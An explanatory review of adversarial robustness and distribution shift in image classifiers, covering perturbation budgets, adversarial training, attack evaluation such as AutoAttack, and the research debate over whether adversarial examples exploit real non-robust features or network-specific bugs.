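# Which learned features survive adversarial and distribution-shifted inputs

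## What robustness means and how it is measured

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which compute a score for each class from the pixel values and output the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, to lower a loss, a quantity that rises when the scores favour a wrong class. Robustness is how well the classifier keeps its accuracy when its inputs no longer resemble the training data.

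A probability distribution D over pairs of an input x and its correct label y represents the source of the training data, such as the photographs posted to one website. Standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified samples from D. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified samples from D, not used in training, that it labels correctly.

High clean accuracy does not establish which features a classifier uses, because many different features can lower the training loss. A *feature* is a function of the input that correlates with the label and that a classifier can use. The outline of an ear is a feature for telling cats from dogs. A sofa in the background is also a feature if the cats in the training photographs are mostly indoors, as is a faint pixel pattern that no person would notice. Standard training favours one feature over another only to the extent that using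 it lowers the loss.

### A change of source and a worst-case change

Distribution shift is a difference between D and the distribution Q on which the classifier is used. A *corruption* degrades the image without changing its subject, as when rain on a parking camera's lens blurs the number plates. In a *domain shift*, the inputs come from a different setting. For example, a shop might train a classifier on its catalogue photographs and then use it on customers' phone snapshots. A *subpopulation shift* changes the proportions of the same kinds of input. If a pet-sorting app was trained on photographs in which nearly all the dogs were outdoors and nearly all the cats indoors, a user who keeps dogs in a flat will probably give it a much higher proportion of indoor dogs.

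For that user the sofa is a *spurious feature*, because its correlation with the label holds in the training data but weakens or reverses elsewhere. Relying on it is a *shortcut*. The ear outline is a *core feature*, because its relation to the label holds across all the distributions under consideration. Average accuracy can hide reliance on a shortcut. If indoor dogs make up 3% of the test photographs, a classifier can mislabel all of them and still score 97%. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, and some training methods optimize it directly.

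An *adversarial perturbation* is a change δ to a single input, kept within a stated size, that someone has chosen to make the classifier err. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier outputs and S for the set of allowed changes. The two kinds of error are then

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq y\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{some } \delta\in S \text{ gives } f(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

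Distribution-shift error is the average error on new inputs that nobody selected with this classifier in mind. Adversarial error is measured on inputs from the original distribution, but an attacker may choose a different perturbation δ for each one. In a white-box attack, the attacker also knows the network's weights, while in a black-box attack they see only its outputs. True robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial error. The definitions don't imply a relationship between the two errors, so only experiments can show whether a classifier that does well on one also does well on the other.

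### Budgets, and why small changes add up

The set S usually contains every δ up to some length ε, called the perturbation budget. Length is commonly measured in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 length is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 budget limits the changes jointly, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. With ε = 0.5 on an image of 3,072 values, an attacker can change one value by half the range, or all of them by about 2.3/255 each.

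That image size is the one in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece. Take a classifier simple enough to follow by hand, with a single score that is the weighted sum of the 3,072 values, where a positive score means "cat". Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each value by 8/255 where its weight is negative and lowers it by 8/255 where its weight is positive. Each value contributes a drop of only 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.0003, and all 3,072 contributions point the same way:

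$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

The cat image's score falls from +0.5 to −0.46, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.017, because its contributions mostly cancel. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of at most 0.28 with the same weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and an average weight size m, the score moves by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ length of the perturbation stays at ε. They tested this on a linear model that told scanned handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with a large ε of 0.25. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear around each input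 to be vulnerable for the same reason. Their attack based on this idea, the *fast gradient sign method*, computes whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises it.

The gradient-sign attack works well on deep networks, but the linear explanation for it is less well supported. Many networks are piecewise linear, made of flat regions that join at creases. If the explanation were right, an image and its perturbed copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they usually do not, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. Counting creases doesn't measure how sharply the function bends at each one, so some version of the linear explanation may still hold. Whether or not it does, the arithmetic shows that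 high dimension alone is enough to make a classifier fragile.

### Useful features and robustly useful ones

Ilyas and colleagues turned the notion of a fragile feature into a definition in 2019. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, restate it for several classes. A feature φ maps an input to one number per class, and 𝕀_y is a vector with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 everywhere else, so the product 𝕀_y · φ(x) picks out the number that φ gives to the right answer. The feature is *ρ-useful* if

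$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\mathbb{I}_y\cdot\phi(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho,$$

and *γ-robustly useful* under a set of perturbations Δ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{I}_y\cdot\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

A useful feature supports the correct label on average, and a robustly useful one still does so after an attacker has altered each input separately to weaken that support as much as possible. A *non-robust feature* is useful for some positive ρ but not robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. It predicts the label on clean data, but an attacker can make it support the wrong label on average.

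Suppose a linear feature gives the correct class an average score of 0.5 and puts a weight of 0.01 on each of the 3,072 input values. It is 0.5-useful, but with a budget of 8/255 the attacker can reduce the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.96. The worst-case average is then −0.46, so the feature is non-robust. Now suppose a second feature is equally useful but reads only 100 values, with weights of 0.05. The attacker can reduce its score by 100 × 0.05 × 8/255, about 0.16, which leaves 0.34, so this feature is robust. Robustness in this sense also depends on the budget. At 1/255, the first feature would lose only 0.12, and both would be robust.

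The definition covers patterns in the data, but some perturbations may succeed without changing any of them. Crawford and colleagues call perturbations "adversarial bugs" when they exploit a blind spot of one particular trained network. Distinguishing these from perturbations that do change patterns in the data requires experiments, such as building training sets in which only non-robust features predict the label.

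### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each clean input in the loss with the most harmful allowed version of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed it as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the input change that raises the loss most, while the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

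Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from a random point within the budget around x and then repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big).$$

The gradient ∇ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The step moves each value by α in that direction, and the projection Π returns any value that has moved beyond the budget to the budget's edge. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The trainer then updates the weights on the perturbed image as it would on an ordinary one, and the next time that image comes up, it reruns the attack against the updated network. This is typically more than ten times slower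 than standard training.

To test whether a few gradient steps get near the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that uses only gradients, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. When the perturbation budget was large, networks trained against the cruder one-step gradient sign method overfitted to its perturbations and had no robustness to PGD.

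TRADES, the other objective in wide use, makes the balance between clean and robust accuracy adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: inputs the classifier gets wrong anyway, and inputs it gets right but which lie within the budget of a decision boundary, the surface where the output label changes. Their loss has a term for each:

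$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and CE is the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, on the clean input. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. The second term does not depend on the label, so it penalises any change in the prediction, including a change away from a wrong one. The weight β (1/λ in the notation of Zhang and colleagues) sets how much stable predictions count relative to clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured the following on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

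| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the parameter increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robustness. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5 more points and raises accuracy under attack by 6. On MNIST, the same sweep lowered clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%, probably because the task is easier.

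### Why a weak attack misleads

The right-hand column of that table depends on the attack as well as the network. A better attack might succeed where the one used failed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They also noted that an earlier defence had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the attack used to test that defence must have missed perturbations that would have worked.

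The gap is often far larger than ten points, because gradient attacks need informative gradients and a defence can make gradients uninformative without removing a single adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that one machine-learning conference had accepted that year and found that seven depended on this effect. Some contained a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image first. Some were random, so a single gradient reflected only one random draw. In others the computation was so deep that gradients vanished or exploded. An attacker can get around these obstacles by using a smooth approximation of the filter or similar step when computing the gradient, averaging over many random draws, or re-expressing the input so that the deep computation drops out. With these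 methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not have this problem.

They also listed symptoms of the problem. If a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the attack that should be stronger has got stuck. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should bring accuracy to zero, and if it does not, the attack is broken.

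Gradients can also vanish through rounding. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same, but the probability of the top class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) aims to fix both this problem and PGD's fixed step size, which the experimenter has to choose and can easily choose badly.

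Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune anything for a new defence. Two of them are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size, restarting from the best point so far, whenever progress stalls. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that rescaling cannot affect, in its basic form

$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

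where z_y is the score of the correct class and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies top and bottom alike and cancels. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all: it tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

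Croce and Hein ran the ensemble of four attacks on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, and another from 31.4% to zero. The variety of the attacks matters as much as the strength of any one. Against a defence with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the better of the two PGD variants reduced accuracy to 32.3%. Random search, the weakest of the four attacks on most of the CIFAR-10 models, reduced it to 20.4%, and all four together reduced it to 18.5%.

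These results are for networks from 2020 and before, but the problem persists and can also affect TRADES. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, changing only the random seed. One network scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another scored 28.7% and 10.4%, so the network that looked better under PGD was about half as robust under AutoAttack. At a batch size of 256, this large gap between the two attacks appeared in all ten runs with β = 1, seven of ten with β = 3, and none with β = 6. That casts some doubt on the upper rows of the table above, which rest on PGD alone, though Li and colleagues found the problem less likely with fewer classes. If the figures in those rows are too high, raising β improves robustness more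 than the table suggests.

AutoAttack also gives an upper limit, but a tighter one, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences. Someone studying a particular defence may still find an attack that its four fixed attacks miss. To account for this, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists the best known figure for each model next to the AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

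### Robust to what

Every number so far was measured for a particular S. Croce and Hein's tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for most CIFAR-10 models, 4/255 or 3 for ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes), and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. A score at one of these budgets carries over to smaller budgets of the same kind, but generally not to anything else. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network remained robust at every ℓ∞ budget up to the 0.3 used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited robustness under other measures of distance.

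Many harmless changes fall outside all of these sets. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values by far more than 8/255, yet a viewer wouldn't notice. Fog, a new camera and a scene with many dogs in a flat also fall outside them. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify the data, the kind and size of change and, where an attacker is involved, the attack. For example, Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and found 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Neither figure estimates the network's accuracy in fog.

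## Experiments that train on altered data

If every successful attack were an adversarial bug, better training might remove the problem. An experimenter can test whether ordinary photographs contain non-robust features by altering the training images so that only one kind of feature still predicts the label, training a new network on them, and testing it on ordinary photographs. If the network does well, the remaining features were enough for it to learn the task. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tried this with both robust and non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and much of the later work repeats or disputes their results.

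### Copying images through a robust network

To keep only the robust features, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The last layer of an image classifier computes the class scores as weighted sums of a list of numbers, called the network's *representation* of the image. Anything in the image that affects the scores has to affect that list first. Write g(x) for the robust network's representation of x. For each training photograph x with label y, they picked another training photograph x′ at random and adjusted its pixels until its representation nearly matched that of x:

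$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2,\qquad \text{starting from } x_r=x'.$$

On CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 gradient steps per image. The finished image x_r went into the new training set with the label y. If x shows a frog and x′ a truck, x_r contains the features the robust network uses to recognise the frog, and the rest is left over from the truck. The leftover features should be uncorrelated with the label, because x′ was a random choice. That holds only if the gradient steps don't change features outside the representation, which Ilyas and colleagues assumed.

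They then trained a new network on these images with standard training and attacked it with PGD on the ordinary test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. Their CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
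| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images copied through the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images copied through the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row gained some robustness from a change of data alone, so the architecture and the training method can't be the only causes of fragility. It is still far less robust than the adversarially trained network. Some of the shortfall comes from the mismatch between altered training images and ordinary test photographs. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained this way kept 62% accuracy on test photographs altered by the same procedure and 48% on ordinary ones.

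In the fourth row, the images copied through a standard network still look like x′, so a person would see a truck labelled "frog". Yet a network trained only on these images labelled 87.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues then built two more training sets from ordinary adversarial perturbations. They trained a standard network, chose a target class t for each training photograph, and used PGD to perturb the photograph, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, to make the network output t. They added the perturbed photograph to the new set with the label t. In the random-label set, t was a random class. In the shifted-label set, t was the class after the true one in a fixed cycle, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled "deer". The images look unchanged to a person, and every shifted label looks wrong.

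A new network can fit the shifted-label set using either robust features or the patterns that the perturbations added. A perturbation this small cannot reverse robust features, so a network that relies on them learns to label the outline of a bird "cat". On ordinary test photographs, it will call birds "cats" and cats "deer", and score close to zero. Learning the pattern that made the first network output "cat" for a bird helps on the test set only if ordinary photographs of cats contain the same pattern. A pattern that came from an accident of the first network's weights would not appear in cat photographs that neither network has trained on. So if the new network labels ordinary cats correctly more often than chance, the perturbation must have added a feature that real cats have. That feature must be non-robust, because a small perturbation was enough to put it into a picture of a bird.

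Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The network trained on the shifted-label set scored 43.7%, and the one trained on the random-label set scored 63.3%. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, the scores were 64.4% and 87.9%. These results are from 2019, and they held up when Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in 2026 and got 33.4% and 62.0%. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which they took the perturbations from a robust network, which small changes rarely fool. Training on the shifted-label set then gave 5.8%, as the argument predicts.

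The random-label result is the weaker evidence of the two, although its accuracy is higher. Suppose a robust feature averages +1 on cats and −1 on dogs, and a perturbation can move it by only 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are an even mix of cats and dogs, so the feature starts with an average of zero in both classes. The perturbation moves the averages to +0.1 and −0.1, and a network can learn from that difference. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect with ten provably robust linear features. A linear classifier that used only those features reached 23.5% on the test set after training on the random-label set, and 6.8% after training on the shifted-label set. Robust features therefore explain a substantial part of the 63.3%, and possibly more than Goh's simple classifier could detect. They can't explain the 43.7%, because in the shifted-label set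 they favour the wrong class.

### Is the second network only imitating the first?

The labels in these sets come from a trained network's outputs, so the new network might simply be learning to imitate the first, which is called *distillation*. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this can happen without any perturbation. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on those unaltered photographs reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the labelled clothing pictures then read 91% of real digits correctly.

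Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they were claiming distillation of features. A network that has learned to connect green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field "frog", and a second network trained on that mistake can learn the same connection. But the shifted labels follow a fixed rule rather than the first network's natural mistakes. A network that learns from the visible content of these images therefore learns the wrong classes, and anything useful it learns must come from the perturbations.

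Another of Wallace's examples shows why the test has to use new photographs. He gave 32 random points random labels, trained a network to memorise them, and then trained a second network only on adversarial versions of the points. The second network labelled 23 of the original 32 correctly, although random labels contain no pattern to learn. A network can therefore acquire what another has only memorised. Ilyas and colleagues tested on unseen photographs, where such memorisation doesn't help.

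### Attacks that teach nothing

If imitation were the whole explanation, any perturbation that fools the first network should do as a teacher. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that fail. He trained ten more networks on the same data from different random starting weights. He then looked for perturbations that made the attacked network f output the target class while the other networks f_i kept giving the correct one, by minimising

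$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big].$$

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but produced the target class in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of attack. Training on ordinary PGD examples gave 23.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set, and training on his gave 2.5%. His perturbations change one network's output without adding anything found in real photographs of the target class.

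He also built a dataset on which a network can become fragile even though every useful pattern in the data is robust. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds even when an attacker moves each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. After a deep network was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels seems to force the decision boundary close to individual images.

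Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this, and pointed out that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit features of the data. On that claim, even a network with no flaws would be open to attack. They noted that in Nakkiran's results, the attacks that fail to transfer between networks also fail as training data. They would expect this if attacks transfer because separately trained networks learn the same fragile features.

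Nakkiran objected that every dataset has non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. For example, one can add to a robust feature a term that is zero on real photographs but changes steeply on images slightly different from them. The sum is useful and non-robust, although its usefulness comes entirely from the robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows this, but argued that such features could not explain their experimental result. An attack on such a feature would change only the added term, so a network trained on the shifted-label set would learn the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the test set, whereas the actual network scored 43.7%.

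*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that the critics of the 2019 paper failed to refute its argument and ended up replicating and extending its results. That describes the experiments fairly, but it gives too little credit to Nakkiran, who showed that the 2019 paper's title is overstated.

### How many attacks are bugs

Nakkiran's perturbations took deliberate effort, so they don't show how often an ordinary attack works in the same way. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. They trained four further copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and averaged their outputs into an ensemble f̃. For an original image x_src and its perturbed version x_adv, their measure is

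$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The denominator ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for clean images of the two classes. If an attack makes the network classify a cat as a deer, a value of 1 means that the perturbation moved the ensemble's output as far as replacing the cat with a real deer would. A value near 0 means that the attack fooled only the attacked network, so it counts as an adversarial bug.

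They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of PGD and looked only at successful attacks. The table gives the share with a value below 0.10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard network: robust accuracy | Standard network: bugs among successful attacks | Adversarially trained network: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained network: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
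| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With a very small budget, the attack mostly finds bugs. With a larger one, it changes features that the whole ensemble uses, probably because those features shape the gradients that PGD follows. With adversarial training, this shift happens at much larger budgets. At the usual budget of 8/255, more than a third of the attacks that fooled the adversarially trained network hardly affected the other copies. The shares depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01 instead of 0.10, bugs make up only 23.1% of the successful attacks on the standard network at 1/255. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based attacks to lie on a continuum.

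They checked the measure first by repeating Nakkiran's test. Training on non-transferring attacks gave 7.8% with shifted labels and 11.3% with random ones, so the networks again learned almost nothing from these attacks. The second check used *data augmentation*, the routine practice of randomly flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recolouring images during training. A network trained this way should come to rely on patterns that survive such changes, and a bug that depends on exact pixel values probably would not survive them. Crawford and colleagues made both kinds of attack image with a budget of 16/255 and applied the same random changes to them. After the changes, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD images kept the target label. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring images did, while 85.7% of the non-transferring images went back to the label of the original photograph.

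The distinction also helped to explain why *sharpness-aware minimization*, a training method that guards against worst-case changes to a network's weights instead of its inputs, makes networks somewhat more robust to small perturbations. The method seems to remove bugs and leave the features as fragile as before, although other researchers had suggested that it teaches networks more robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that, at a perturbation size of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changed the features averaged 0.013, the same as for a standard network, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained one.

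These experiments take transfer between copies of a model as evidence that an attack uses features of the data. But the copies also share an architecture and a training method, so a weakness caused by either would also transfer and be counted as a feature. The training experiments make this less likely for typical PGD attacks, but they can't rule it out for any single image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to overlap between features inside a network that represents more features than it has dimensions.

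### What the "robust" dataset contains

The results from images copied through a robust network have held up less well than those from mislabelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the dataset of copied images and trained a network on it. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network kept 15.7% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD and 3.7% under AutoAttack. Much of the robustness reported in 2019 may therefore have appeared only because the attack used to test it was weak.

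Crawford and colleagues compared standard training on a "robust" dataset with adversarial training on the original images. Clean accuracy was similar, at 84.5% and 87.8%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, robust accuracy was 42.2% for the network trained on the "robust" dataset and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. The 8/255 test is harsher than the CIFAR-10 tests in the 2019 paper, because changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the largest budget in those tests. However, the adversarially trained network was meant to withstand this budget, and almost none of its robustness carried over to the network trained on the "robust" dataset.

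Li and colleagues concluded from the failure that robust features are not enough, and that the network has weaknesses of its own that no change of data can fix. If so, the attacks that beat the new network should mostly be bugs. Crawford and colleagues found that most are not. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks had a value below 0.10. They then used the new network as the filter to copy the images again. The copies looked like the random starting photographs, as they do with a standard network, and little like the photographs they were supposed to copy, because the new network had gone back to non-robust features.

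A new network trained on the copied images could still learn features that an attacker can easily reverse, because the copying step controls only what one robust network computes from the pixels, and another network can compute something else from them. Suppose the robust network recognises fur by adding up hundreds of faint patterns, so that reversing a few of them barely changes the total. An image copied through that network must contain the faint patterns, but a new network under standard training may rely on only a handful of them, which an attacker can easily reverse. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier evidence that robust features are built from non-robust ones in roughly this way.

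Calling the dataset "robust" is therefore misleading, although the word accurately describes the network that made it. The 2019 experiment did not remove the non-robust features, so it can't show what standard training would do without them. It still supports the weaker conclusion that the choice of training images affects robustness. At 3/255, the network trained on the copied images scored 42.2% and a standard network scored 3.7%, although both figures come from PGD alone. The argument from the mislabelled photographs does not depend on the copied images.

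### Useful for which task?

Li and colleagues' second objection was that a pattern can predict labels and still carry very little information about what is in the picture. They therefore tested whether non-robust features help a network that learns without labels, comparing ordinary supervised training with three such methods. *Contrastive learning* trains a network to give two altered versions of one image similar representations. *Masked image modelling* trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. After training each network on an altered dataset, they fitted a linear classifier to its representation, using that dataset's labels, and measured accuracy on the normal test set. *Relative usefulness* is this accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original images. Their CIFAR-10 results compare images copied through a robust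 network with images copied through a standard one.

| Training method | Copied through a robust network | Copied through a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked images | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with supervised training and at most 0.141 with the other methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning rather than "real" features.

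The way the dataset is made may explain much of the gap. An image copied through a standard network looks like a random photograph with a faint pattern over it, and only the label connects the photograph to the pattern. A method that ignores labels will mostly learn the visible content, which in this dataset has nothing to do with the class. A low score is therefore expected even if the pattern is a real property of the class it came from. The comparison also uses "useful" in a different sense from Ilyas and colleagues, who call a feature useful if it correlates with the label. The supervised score of 0.914 confirms that these features do.

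A separate experiment avoids both problems by perturbing ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. This suggests that the training objective strongly influences which fragile features a network learns.

Evidence from *one-class classification*, where the task is to tell one kind of object from everything else, is harder to interpret. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three small classifiers to separate drones from birds, aircraft and other objects, then attacked them to build random-label datasets. A new classifier learned nothing useful from the perturbations made with one of the networks, EfficientNetB0, even for images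 perturbed in the same way. Lau, Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that networks sometimes learn features that are neither robust nor predictive. But this result comes from ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, which they used because the usual small budgets had little effect on these classifiers. The method assumes that perturbations leave the visible features intact, but a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. At 4/255, a new classifier learned something from the perturbations of all three networks. The case shows a limit of the method more than it counts against the 2019 result.

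### Training towards non-robust features

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) reversed the usual aim and deliberately trained networks to rely on non-robust features. The paper studthe *model inversion attack*, in which someone uses a trained classifier to reconstruct what its training images looked like. If each class is a person, the attack may recover a face.

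Torp and colleagues report three results that don't fit the usual explanation for such leaks, which is that the network depends too closely on its training data, with outright memorisation as the extreme case. Recent defences that hinder reconstruction do not reduce a standard measure of how strongly the network depends on its data. Networks that memorised their training sets as fully as possible still resisted reconstruction. An attacker could also reconstruct images from networks trained without 97% of the pixels.

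Torp and colleagues argue that a classifier's vulnerability to inversion attacks depends on the kind of features it uses. The attacker searches for an image that the classifier assigns strongly to a class. That image probably has to look like the class if the classifier relies on robust features, but it can be unrecognisable if the classifier relies on faint patterns, which are non-robust features. Their method, Anti Adversarial Training (AT-AT), pushes the network towards such patterns during training. In tests on high-resolution images under three inversion attacks, it gave better privacy at higher accuracy than seven existing defences. They also found that the existing defences had been moving networks towards non-robust features, though they weren't designed to.

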